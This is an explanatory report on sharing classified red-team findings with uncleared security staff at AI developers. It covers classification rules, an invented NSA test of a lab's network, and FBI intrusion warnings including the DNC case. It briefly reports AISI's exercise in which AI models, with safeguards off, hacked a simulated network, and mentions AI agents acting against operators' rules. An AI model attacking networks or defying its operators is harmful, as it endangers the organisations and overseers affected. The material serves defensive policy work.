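# Sharing Classified Red-Team Findings with Company Security Staff Who Have No Clearance

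## What a classified finding is and why the company's own defenders may not read it

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation's defences, with its permission, to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does. They try to break in as a real intruder would, record what worked, and report to the organisation. Each finding in the report describes one weakness, the evidence for it, how the testers exploited it, and how to fix it. The organisation's engineers then fix the weaknesses, and a careful organisation asks for a retest, in which the testers try the same attacks again.

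Most red-team testing is commercial, and the report goes straight to the people who need it. But a government agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also defends the government's secret networks, knows attack methods that private testers don't, partly because it watches foreign spies at work and partly because it breaks into networks itself. A company that holds something a foreign state wants has good reason to ask for government testers, but their findings may be classified, and the engineers who run the company's network usually have no clearance to read them.

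The most pressing case at present is probably a company that develops frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. Its main secret is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in increasing order of the harm officials expect if it gets out. A personnel clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to one of these levels.

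A person may read a classified finding only if they have both a clearance and a need to know, which means that their task requires the information. An engineer who holds a Top Secret clearance and runs a company's payroll system may not read a Secret finding about the data centre, because her work doesn't require it. Her colleague who runs the data centre's network needs to know but has no clearance, so he may not read it either. A cleared manager may not explain the finding to him, since the rules cover the information in any form, including conversation.

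AI developers have been hiring people with government pasts. Constantin (2026), citing Financial Times reporting, writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for roles that watch its own staff. A past career in intelligence does not guarantee a current clearance. Even where these hires have one, only a few people near the top can hear a finding, and they cannot repeat it to the uncleared staff who have to fix the router.

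Many ordinary engineers do the work of fixing security flaws. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to a source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Clearing a group like that would be slow, and impossible for some of its members. The government grants clearances, with rare exceptions, only to US citizens, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, as Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* notes.

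### Too vague to use, or too detailed to release

When a government classifies a hole in a private company's network, it is often protecting its tradecraft rather than the hole itself. Tradecraft means the secret tools, techniques and sources that testers or spies use. A hacking technique works best while defenders don't know about it, and an agency may be using the same one against a foreign ministry. A finding can also expose a source. If the testers explain that they tried a certain way in because a foreign service favours it, they reveal that somebody is watching that service.

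A real weakness shows why the wording of a finding matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set AI models to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's later disclosure that it had misconfigured a router. The mistake let the attacker forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The attacker could then reach protected services and the domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in, without first breaking into any outward-facing machine.

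An engineer who reads the full finding knows which device to look at, what to change and how to check the repair. In this case, the router should reject outside traffic that claims an inside address. A cautious official might rewrite the finding as a warning that poor separation between parts of the network could let an intruder reach sensitive servers. That warning is true and reveals nothing sensitive, but it is nearly useless to someone with several hundred devices to look after, who can't tell from it where to begin or when the job is finished.

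AISI would have lost nothing by giving full detail, since forging addresses is an old trick. If the testers had got through using an unpublished flaw in the router's software, the same paragraph would have revealed that flaw to everyone who read it, including anyone reading the company's email. The company can't fix the hole if the finding is too vague to act on, but a fully detailed finding may reveal the testers' methods.

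But the details that help the engineer most are not always the ones that reveal most about the NSA. The name of the router helps the engineer a lot and reveals little to a spy, while the name of the testers' software, or the reason they thought of that router, reveals a lot to a spy and helps the engineer little. Much depends on how often the useful details can be separated from the sensitive ones. The hard cases are those where the engineer needs to know the technique itself.

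AI developers face a real risk of exposure. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with illegal recording, not espionage, alleging that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character". The Indian Express article cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. Still, an agency deciding how much to write down will consider where the document will be kept.

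### What the government has offered AI developers

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Section 4(c), on protecting the technology, orders the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence (who oversees the US intelligence agencies) and the Director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October 2026. They are to do this through the NSA's AI Security Center. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the center is in the part of the NSA that already works with defence contractors and other industry.

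The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, "joint AI red-team exercises", joint security research, better physical and cyber security for data centres, technical support like that which defence suppliers receive, and help with personnel vetting. All of it is optional for both sides. Under its general provisions, the memorandum depends on available funds and gives no company an enforceable right.

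A joint AI red-team exercise could target only models, or also the networks and other systems they run on. In the AI industry, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model give dangerous answers or break its own rules. To a network engineer, it means attacking the network. Section 6 does not define "red-team", but it does define "AI security", which covers protection across an "AI technology stack" of chips, storage, cloud services and networking as well as models. Since 4(c) aims to secure the technology, the wider reading seems natural. But the drafters did not need the word "AI" if they meant ordinary network attacks, and data-centre security has its own entry in the list.

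Outside summaries don't resolve the ambiguity. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* refers to "joint red-team exercises", which most security people would take to mean tests of networks, while Horizon's summary keeps the word "AI". The ambiguity probably matters more for what the agencies plan to offer than for what is allowed, because a list of things that partnerships "may include" does not rule out a network test that a company asks for.

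The other gap, which is harder to resolve through interpretation, is that Section 4(c) has no provision on how results would reach uncleared staff. Help with personnel vetting comes closest, but vetting need not end in a clearance. It could equally mean screening job applicants, since Constantin reports that Anthropic has told investors that people seek employment with it under false identities. The comparison with defence suppliers also hints at an answer, although many of those companies already have cleared staff and a government customer. Officials may have dealt with the question elsewhere, since the memorandum promises a classified annex within 90 days, but the uncleared engineers could not read that either.

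A news search up to early December 2026, after the October deadline, found no announcement of a partnership under section 4(c), though partners might have reasons to keep quiet. The AI Security Center seems to have been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, a name that appeared in an October press release from the NSA (2026) after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". With two civilian agencies, the center issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. Judging by ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover AI agents that act against their operators' rules and include a step for the company to notify the government, but they do not cover information going from the government to the company.

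The task force described in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* may produce something relevant. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and has 120 days to report. Its charter includes a review of how the government handles reports of breaches and hacks, which is a related but different subject.

### Secret results from model tests

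The government's programme for testing AI models also raises this difficulty. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks, to build a "classified benchmarking process" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) that measures how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Taking part is voluntary, but if a developer agrees, officials may test the model for up to 30 days before its launch, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

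Leading AI companies agreed to the detailed framework at a White House meeting in August 2026, and the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives some of the terms, based on accounts from people with knowledge of the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one source said neither condition was clearly defined. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who has access. Later that month, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the programme.

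A developer may never learn how its own model scored. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the NSA's director makes that judgement, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Budd. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

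His objection is about fairness, but there is also a practical one. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping hackers would like to know which attacks the model managed. A bare label leaves that out, but the full results might reveal which attacks the NSA worries about and how it tests for them. Silence does less harm here than with a network test, because a developer can run its own hacking tests on its model and build safeguards from the results. It has no substitute for being told about a hole in its network that only the government's testers have found.

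### Has any state tested an AI developer's own defences?

News searches up to early December 2026 found no publicly documented case of an agency running a classified red-team test on a company's own networks. That is weak evidence that no such test has happened, because neither the agency nor the company would much want to publicize one. The White House has said it is working with technology companies to test advanced models and find security weaknesses, according to a wire report carried by EdexLive, but the report does not mention tests of the companies' own networks.

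The closest case on record is AISI's Zero Energy exercise, though it is not very close. AISI tested whether AI models could attack the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took over the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reported that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the attackers a better start than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result does suggest that skilled attacks are getting cheap, which makes it more dangerous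 to leave a known weakness unrepaired. AISI could publish the details partly because the company was not real.

*The Right Answer to AI-Enabled Hacking Is Defensive Overmatch*, an opinion newsletter piece by amuseonx, reports that a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic through outside business software and reached meeting transcripts, pay records and internal chat threads. The piece is arguing a case, so its framing deserves some caution, but it also reports that Anthropic disputes Cathedral's version, says the testers never reached source code or model weights, and has closed the pathways they used. Cathedral had sent Anthropic a write-up of its findings, and the engineers who had to act on it needed no clearance to read it.

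## Deciding before the test which parts will be classified

Cathedral could share its write-up with Anthropic's engineers because a private startup has no power to classify information. The NSA has that power, so when its testers find something, someone must decide whether each part of the finding is classified. Officials can make most of these decisions before the test starts, and the law limits their choices more than a company might expect.

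### The four conditions

The legal test comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It still governed classification in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises how agencies keep secrets. An official may classify information only if all of these hold:

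1. The official has written authority to classify, which comes from the president, an agency head or another senior official.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had somebody produce it.
3. The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
4. The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can say what the damage would be.

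Two of the eight categories matter most for a red team. Category (c) covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, along with code-making and code-breaking. Category (g) covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure "relating to the national security", which here means only national defence and foreign relations. The classification level depends on the expected damage, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

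An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. But the first rule cannot be enforced in court, and the official need not write down the expected damage when making the decision. Under eCFR's *Classification*, the federal rule that puts the order into practice, the official must defend the decision in writing only if someone later challenges it or demands access to the information.

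### Can a company's weakness be a government secret?

Suppose government testers discover that a company's backup server accepts connections from anywhere. Officials who want to classify that fact have a reasonable case. The second condition depends on who produced the information, regardless of who owns the server, and government employees produced this finding. Category (g) is not limited to government systems. If the company is an AI developer, an official could describe the damage as a foreign state copying the weights and gaining a model that it can use for weapons or spying. The White House's June memorandum helps support that argument, since it ranks AI among the technologies that will most transform national security.

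The first argument against classifying a weakness is that it existed before the testers arrived. The company owns the server and its settings, and an engineer who found the same mistake would be free to write it down or email it to a colleague. The order does not define "control", so it is unclear whether permission to run a test gives the government any control over what the test finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the system's purpose as protecting "government-held information", and the company's settings were never held by the government. The phrase "relating to the national security" must also have limits, or it would cover every office network in the country.

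Secrecy about a vulnerability makes sense on a military network, where the people who repair it hold clearances, but in a company it mostly shuts out the people who could fix it. The order lets an official set classification to end at an event instead of on a date. Choosing a successful retest as that event would not solve the problem, because uncleared engineers would have to finish the repair before they were allowed to read what needed repairing.

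The case for classifying the weakness itself therefore looks weak, except perhaps where the same network carries military work. Classifying how the testers found and used it is much easier to justify, since category (c) protects the government's own methods. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration now calls the Department of War, and follows DoD's manual for officials who classify information, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). The manual lists US cyber capabilities, methods of operation, and anything that shows how much an agency knows about a subject among the things intelligence officials normally classify.

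Under the manual, officials also cannot classify unmodified commercial hardware, even when it is a critical part of a secret project, but they may classify the link between the hardware and the project. By the same reasoning, a company's router and the company's use of it are not secret, but the NSA's ability to get through the router may be.

Companies may sometimes want more secrecy than officials do, because a finding can make them look careless. The order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or to restrain competition, so a finding cannot be classified just to hide a developer's lapse from customers.

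### An invented test, part by part

In an invented case, a frontier AI developer called Wexcombe asks the NSA to attack its network. The testers get in through a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about in the remote-access product staff use to log in from home. They then take over a service account (one that belongs to a program rather than a person) that can open far more than its job requires. They use it to reach a large dummy file that stands in for the model weights, and copy the file out through a backup channel that nobody monitors.

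The testers now have three findings, one for each weakness. Each finding has six parts: the weakness, the route the testers took, the tool they used, the evidence that it worked, the consequence for Wexcombe, and the repair.

DoD suggests asking whether any piece of intelligence reveals a source, a method or a mission, and says analysts can usefully convey intelligence without revealing any of them. In a red-team finding, the tool is usually what reveals a method. The weakness, the consequence and the repair are mostly facts about Wexcombe. The route can be sensitive or not, because the backup channel itself reveals nothing, but the testers' reason for trying it might reveal a source.

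Evidence needs the most care because testers collect it to prove that they got in, rarely with sharing in mind. A screenshot of a successful break-in may include the name of the tool or the address the testers attacked from. The same proof often exists in a harmless form, such as a line in Wexcombe's own login records.

Whether a method is worth protecting depends largely on how ordinary it is. Under the manual, a conventional method normally needs no classification, while one more advanced than anything in universities or private industry does. Taking over a service account is conventional, since commercial testers do it routinely. An unpublished way into a widely used product may need classification because the NSA may still be relying on it. The table shows one defensible way to mark the three findings.

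| Part | Remote-access flaw | Service account | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Secret: the flaw, which its maker doesn't know about | Unclassified: the account can open more than it needs | Unclassified: nobody monitors the channel |
| Route | Secret: how the testers used the flaw to get in | Unclassified: they logged in as the account | Unclassified: they sent the file out as if it were a backup |
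| Tool | Secret: software the NSA wrote for this flaw | Unclassified: a tool that commercial testers also use | Unclassified: Wexcombe's own backup program |
| Evidence | Secret: a recording of the break-in | Unclassified: login records | Unclassified: the time and size of the transfer |
| Consequence | Unclassified: an outsider could reach the internal network | Unclassified: an intruder could open the files that hold the weights | Unclassified: an intruder could take the weights unnoticed |
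| Repair | Secret: the setting that blocks the flaw. Unclassified: advice to limit what the remote-access server can reach | Unclassified: cut the account's rights | Unclassified: monitor the channel and limit transfers |

Wexcombe would not want the unclassified entries on the internet, and other rules can restrict who sees them. But its uncleared engineers could read them and repair the account and the backup channel without learning how the testers got in. If someone had classified the whole test as one item, the engineers would have seen none of it.

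### Writing the guide

A table like this comes from a classification guide, a written list of which kinds of information in a project are classified, at what level and for how long. Agencies were using more than two thousand guides when President Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

One official must approve each guide personally and in writing. That official needs authority to classify at the highest level the guide uses, and must either supervise the information or be the agency's senior official for classification. For the Wexcombe test, this would probably be a senior NSA manager responsible for the testing programme. The testers don't need this authority because they follow the guide when they write their report, which is called derivative classification.

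The guide's writers first check what other officials have already decided. If an existing NSA guide makes a hacking tool Secret, the Wexcombe guide cannot make it Unclassified. Other guides may matter too, because the June memorandum from the White House also orders the NSA's director and others to submit standard methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels", and some of those methods may arrive already classified. The writers then list each element of information with its level, the category that justifies it, and the date or event that ends its classification. They also have to compare their draft with the guides of other agencies that handle similar information, so that one agency doesn't treat as Secret what another releases freely.

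Nobody knows before the test what the testers will find, so the guide has to describe kinds of findings. DoD forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret", which would leave the decision to whoever is writing the report. A guide for Wexcombe would need one line marking flaws the product's maker has already published as Unclassified, and another marking unpublished flaws as Secret. The guide might declassify an unpublished flaw when the maker publishes a fix. DoD also requires a fallback date for declassification, no more than 25 years away.

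Each classified line also has three short statements explaining why the information is valuable, what damage a leak would do, and what wording people may use outside classified channels. For the unpublished flaw, the value might be that it lets the NSA into foreign networks, and the damage might be that its targets would close the hole. The permitted wording might be that the testers "gained access from outside". If no safe wording exists, the writers put "N/A", and a company that saw several of those before a test would know to expect little information.

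Wexcombe does not sign the guide, but it has some claim to be consulted on it. The eCFR rule encourages a guide's writers to consult its users, and DoD requires them to coordinate with the outside parties they can reasonably expect to be affected. Wexcombe's engineers also know which details they need for a repair, which the NSA may not. The company has some leverage because the partnerships are voluntary, and it can ask to settle the guide before it lets anyone in. It could sensibly ask that weaknesses in its own settings, their consequences and their repairs be unclassified by default, with any exceptions spelled out. It could also ask for a copy of the guide. DoD does not allow the public release of even unclassified guides, but an agency might share one with a company under restrictions.

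When a test is urgent, the same official can save time by signing a memorandum with the same kind of table, then incorporate it into a full guide within a year.

### What happens without one

Suppose that the NSA tests Wexcombe without a classification guide. The testers write their report in the order the attack happened. The paragraph on the service account begins by explaining how they got onto the network, so it describes the secret flaw, and they mark it Secret. The paragraph on backups refers to the same break-in, so they mark it Secret too. The whole report takes the level of its most secret paragraph, and none of it can go to the people who run the backups.

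The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified. When only a small part is classified, they should move it to a separate classified addendum whenever practicable. But testers can use an addendum only if they have kept the secret part out of the other paragraphs, and they are more likely to do so if a guide has told them in advance what is classified.

Testers probably have more incentive to classify too much than too little. The order provides for penalties both for disclosing secrets and for classifying without good reason, but a tester who reveals an NSA technique does obvious and serious harm, while one who marks an unimportant paragraph Secret may never hear about it. Congress considered over-classification serious enough to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service notes. DoD also warns that if the lines in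 a classification guide lack detail, the people applying them will interpret them for themselves, which can lead to too much secrecy or too little.

Testers who find something new and lack the authority to classify it must protect it as if it were classified and send it to an agency that can decide. The agency has 30 days to decide. Except in an emergency, when separate rules apply, Wexcombe could go a month with an unfixed vulnerability that the government knows about but Wexcombe's staff do not.

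#### When harmless facts add up

A guide also has to cover harmless facts that become revealing when combined. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that no single item does and that itself meets the test for classification. Combining items that are already classified can also raise their classification level. DoD tells officials not to use this power merely because a lot of information is in one place.

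For example, the Wexcombe table marks as unclassified the statement that an outsider could reach the internal network. But if the remote-access product is the only thing that faces the internet, Wexcombe's engineers could combine that statement with their own inventory and work out which product the NSA can break. The official could avoid this by limiting the report to what an intruder already inside the network could do. The engineers would lose little information about the account and the backup channel, but they would have no hint that they should worry about access from outside.

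Unclassified advice to several companies can also reveal something sensitive when combined. If five AI developers that use the same remote-access product each receive a letter advising them to isolate their remote-access servers, someone who collected all five letters could guess that the government knows of a flaw in the product. One letter alone wouldn't reveal this, and a tester working on one company's report can't foresee it. Under the eCFR rule, testers may classify a combination themselves only where existing guidance covers it, and must refer a new one to an official with the authority to decide. Listing the dangerous combinations in the guide is quicker than referring them.

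A company that thinks an agency has over-classified its findings can object afterwards, but the process is slow. Anyone with lawful access to the information may challenge its marking in writing, and the agency should reply within 60 days. If it hasn't replied after 120 days, the challenger may appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals of all kinds waiting, and ISOO says that more than half were there because agencies had missed their deadlines. Wexcombe's uncleared engineers could not file a challenge, because only people the government has already allowed to see the information may do so.

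## What FBI intrusion warnings show about vague findings

No classified test of a company's network is on public record, so nobody outside government can check how well uncleared engineers can use the parts that officials release. The FBI has faced a similar problem for years, and auditors and congressional committees have reviewed its handling of it. When US agencies learn that hackers have broken into an organisation or are trying to, the FBI warns the organisation, a process called victim notification. The information behind a warning is often classified, and the person who receives it may be an IT manager with no clearance.

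### From an intelligence report to a phone call

The fullest public account of the process is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, which covers warnings from late 2014 to the end of 2017. Some warnings began with a victim reporting an attack, and others with the FBI's own investigations. The warnings most like a classified test finding began with intelligence from another agency, such as the NSA. That intelligence was almost always classified Secret or higher when it reached the FBI.

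CyWatch, an FBI unit, rated how serious the incident was and passed it to a threat manager, a headquarters supervisor who coordinated work against one threat. The threat manager read the intelligence and decided whether to warn the victim. If so, CyWatch sent a request to the field office covering the victim's area, and an agent there visited, phoned or emailed. Agents preferred to visit unless they already knew the victim. They could not reveal classified information, but they were supposed to pass on as much else as would help.

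The agents often also asked to watch the intruder on the victim's network and to have the network's logs, the records of which machines connected to what and when. The victim could refuse both requests unless the FBI had a subpoena or other legal order.

Details got lost along this route for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. The agent who made the call often hadn't worked on the case and relied on the request, which sometimes contained very little. The FBI's policy guide explained when to warn a victim but not what the request or the warning had to include. Victims couldn't look up what to expect either. *EPIC v. FBI* (2017), a summary of a freedom-of-information lawsuit, describes how the FBI blacked out the parts on whether, when and how to notify before releasing its notification procedures.

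The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2019) reports in its audit summary that the need to protect the identities of victims found by another agency also delayed some FBI warnings. Intelligence reports may mask the identities of Americans, which according to an unredacted footnote in the audit include the names of organisations and US internet addresses as well as people. A masked report could therefore omit the two facts an agent needs most, whom to call and which machine to mention. The auditors wanted the FBI and the NSA to automate the FBI's requests for unclassified information from reports the NSA had already issued. The Justice Department blacked out much of the audit's passage on this, so the length of the delays isn't public.

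### What fourteen victims told the auditors

The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices and spoke to staff at the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. They also met or heard from 14 organisations that had received warnings, including technology and manufacturing firms, universities, public utilities and government bodies.

Seven of the 14 said at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, for them to respond meaningfully to the intrusion. Four were dissatisfied with their dealings with the FBI overall. In one of those four cases, the FBI had contacted the wrong person.

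The sample of 14 organisations is tiny compared with the 20,803 notifications in the FBI's tracking system, and the auditors don't claim to have picked it at random. It probably leans towards organisations on good terms with the FBI, since 13 of the 14 said they volunteered information to their local field office. The complaints therefore don't seem to come from people who already disliked the FBI. But the figure of seven includes both late and vague warnings, so it doesn't show how many victims had trouble because of missing detail.

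Even a detailed warning can be useless if it comes late. An FBI agent told one company about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company struggled to recover logs that old and had to bring in an outside firm to deal with the damage. The auditors don't say when the FBI learned of the intrusion, and an attack may go undiscovered for a long time.

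FBI officials told the auditors that classification was usually to blame when warnings were late or lacked detail. Victims and agents described the same obstacle, and some agents said they had needed to get information downgraded before they could share it. But the officials were partly explaining the FBI's own shortcomings, and secrecy doesn't explain why requests between field offices also lacked detail. It's impossible to tell from the FBI's records how much each cause mattered. The records were so unreliable that at least 61 warnings appeared to predate the incidents they were about, and the auditors gave up on calculating the average delay.

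Classification did, however, clearly block one harmless notice. Victims of federal crimes are entitled to a letter about their rights, but none of the 44 victims the auditors checked in one national security case had received it. Although the letter contains no secrets, the unclassified system that sends it does not automatically take in data from national security cases, because so much of that data is classified. An unclassified repair instruction in a Secret file could easily be held up the same way.

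### What a usable warning contains

The auditors asked agents who had complained about poor requests what a victim needs to be told. They gave four items:

- the internet addresses that the malicious activity affected
- the date, or range of dates, when it happened
- anything about the attack that the victim can search for in its logs
- an unclassified tearline, meaning text that officials have written so that people without a clearance can read it

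Victims gave the auditors nearly the same answer. They said a useful warning should include the date and time of the intrusion, an infected address and the activity observed.

A company may have thousands of machines and keep months of logs for each. An address narrows the search to one machine, and a date narrows it to a few hours or days of records. These details let an engineer separate the intruder from ordinary traffic. The tearline gives the agent something to hand over.

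The agents did not ask for permission to tell victims who the intruder was or how the government had found out. This is an encouraging sign that the details defenders need can be separated from those intelligence agencies want to protect, though not always completely, since the date and address of an intrusion can reveal what an agency was watching and when.

In December 2018 the FBI agreed to add minimum contents and timeliness standards for its warnings to its policy guide, and to work with the NSA on faster requests. When the audit came out, all of its recommendations were still open, pending evidence that the FBI had carried them out. The FBI's practice may be much better now than it was for these 14 victims.

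### Seven months of hints at the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the switchboard of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Staff passed the call to the help desk and then to the IT director, Yared Tamene, who worked for an outside contractor. Tamene later gave a sworn account in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017).

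The agent asked Tamene to look for web traffic to an address with a particular ending. He said the intruders might be a group called the Dukes, but gave no date or time, no destination address and no hint of which machine the traffic came from. Tamene's team searched their logs and found nothing.

They also looked up the Dukes and found only one article. Other security firms called the same group APT29 or Cozy Bear. Tamene didn't make the connection at the time, and he thought this might have made it harder to work out what to look for. The agent could probably have mentioned the other names without endangering any source.

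Calls and texts continued at least monthly. Tamene understood that the agent got his information from intelligence agencies and that it was three weeks to a month old by the time it arrived. He was grateful for the warnings but called the information "frustrating in how redacted it was". He does not say the missing details were classified, but that seems likely given their source.

The two men met in February 2016. The agent handed over four or five strips of paper, each with a line or two giving the time of some suspicious traffic in December. Somebody had removed the IP address and the web address. Tamene still said the times were "hugely helpful". His team checked the logs from November through January, in case of a mix-up over time zones, and again found nothing.

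Then the agent sent a list of staff email addresses that the same hackers had targeted with phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. The list included the messages' subject lines and times. Within hours or days, Tamene's team confirmed that several of the messages were real. The spam filter had stopped all but one of them, which somebody had deleted without opening.

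The table lists these three warnings alongside the backup channel finding from the invented test at Wexcombe, in the unclassified form the company's engineers would see.

| | First call, September 2015 | Paper strips, February 2016 | Phishing list, early 2016 | Wexcombe's backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine or account | Not given | Removed | Staff email addresses | The server that sent the file |
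| When | Not given | Times of the traffic | Times of the messages | Time of the transfer |
| What to search for | The ending of a web address | One clue, which the committee removed from the transcript | Subject lines | A transfer of a known size |
| What staff found | Nothing | Nothing | The messages | The transfer, if the server keeps logs |

More detail might not have exposed the hackers in 2015. Phishing messages are easier to find than web traffic, because a mail system keeps a record of each one. Tamene also worried that the DNC's old firewall wasn't recording the right kind of traffic, in which case even a perfect warning might not have helped. When House committee staff asked him whether to blame the DNC's systems, the hackers' skill or the FBI's incomplete information, he said it was probably a combination and declined to rank them. He was also defending his own work. CrowdStrike,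 a security firm the DNC hired later, found the group within a few days using better tools.

The FBI's warnings never led the DNC to an intruder. On 28 April 2016 Tamene's team noticed somebody opening the password stores of many users on one of their servers. The intruders were a second group of Russian hackers, known as Fancy Bear, and Tamene testified that the discovery had nothing to do with anything the FBI had told him.

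A vague warning is also hard to rule out. Tamene rated his concern after the first call at four or five out of ten. It stayed there for seven months, because finding no sign of an intrusion didn't prove there wasn't one. If he'd had a date, a machine and a destination, he would have known from an empty log that either the FBI was mistaken or his logging was broken, and he could have fixed the logging.

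#### Warnings that stay with the IT department

The DNC case also went badly for other reasons. The agent had asked Tamene to investigate without alerting the intruders, so Tamene kept the matter off the DNC's email and briefed his supervisor by phone or in person. By his account, he pressed to involve the chief operating officer and the lawyers in April 2016, when the FBI asked for a large set of email logs.

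The Senate's inquiry blamed both the FBI and the DNC but was harder on the FBI. According to CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies*, the senators found that the FBI had no formal or considered process for escalating its warnings within the DNC and should have escalated them much sooner. Word also spread slowly inside the government. Most of the administration officials interviewed for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* recalled learning of the break-in from the news.

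Congress proposed remedies for both the vagueness of warnings and the rank of the people who received them. According to FCW's *Senate's latest Russia report backs new rules for cyber vendors* (2020), the senators wanted the FBI to "downgrade and share" classified information with defenders where possible, and to identify people with clearances whom it could brief, somewhat as the government had briefed banks in 2013. They also wanted a policy for escalating a warning when a victim doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. A committee report in hearing papers of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) recommended that warnings about state-sponsored attacks go to the highest levels of the victim organisation as soon as possible.

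Going to the top helps with urgency and budgets. It does little for the engineer, who still needs the address and the date.

### How far the comparison holds

A company that invites a test is in several ways better placed than the DNC was. FBI warnings were probably vague partly because the FBI didn't know the details. An agency watching foreign hackers from outside may see a connection leave a network without knowing which machine made it or what the hackers did next. Testers know what they did and when, and they can write down the details that day, while the company still has its logs.

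The FBI may also hold back to protect an investigation. Agents told the auditors that a careless second warning from another agency could frighten off a victim who had agreed to let the FBI watch the hackers, or expose surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying on foreign agents inside the United States. Some agents avoided recording organisations as victims in the FBI's files because that would trigger the letter about victims' rights, and one feared the letter would upset these fragile arrangements. A test has no live intruder to watch, so these reasons for silence mostly don't apply. They could apply if the testers came across a real break-in, and the company should ask beforehand what the testers would do then.

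Before the test begins, Wexcombe can name the people who will receive findings, including an executive who can order repairs, so nobody has to work out whom to call. It can also ask that the testers speak directly to its engineers, which avoids the problem of an agent reading out a request that somebody else wrote. If the NSA won't allow that and sends a liaison officer who wasn't part of the test, the engineers will get the findings secondhand, and their follow-up questions may go unanswered for weeks.

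The comparison with FBI warnings is too optimistic for one of Wexcombe's three findings, the remote-access flaw. The secret behind an FBI warning is usually how the government learned of the intrusion, and an official can often remove that and still give the victim facts about its own network. The same is true of Wexcombe's other two findings. With the remote-access flaw, the weakness itself is the secret. The four items from the agents' list would lead the engineers to the break-in, and so to the product the NSA can break, but not to the setting they need to change.

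A test finding also has to cover the repair, which a warning doesn't have to do. The agents' list is meant to help a victim find an intruder, and it may be enough for that, but it doesn't cover the repair.

If Wexcombe's engineers were told only that "an account with excessive rights could expose sensitive files", they might find 40 accounts that fit the description and fix the worst ten, without being able to tell whether those included the one the testers used. If they knew the name of the service account, the job might take an afternoon. The testers could also return and try the account again, a check that Tamene never had. If the engineers had guessed wrong, a retest would show it, but by then the weights might have been exposed for months.

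## Writing an unclassified version of a finding

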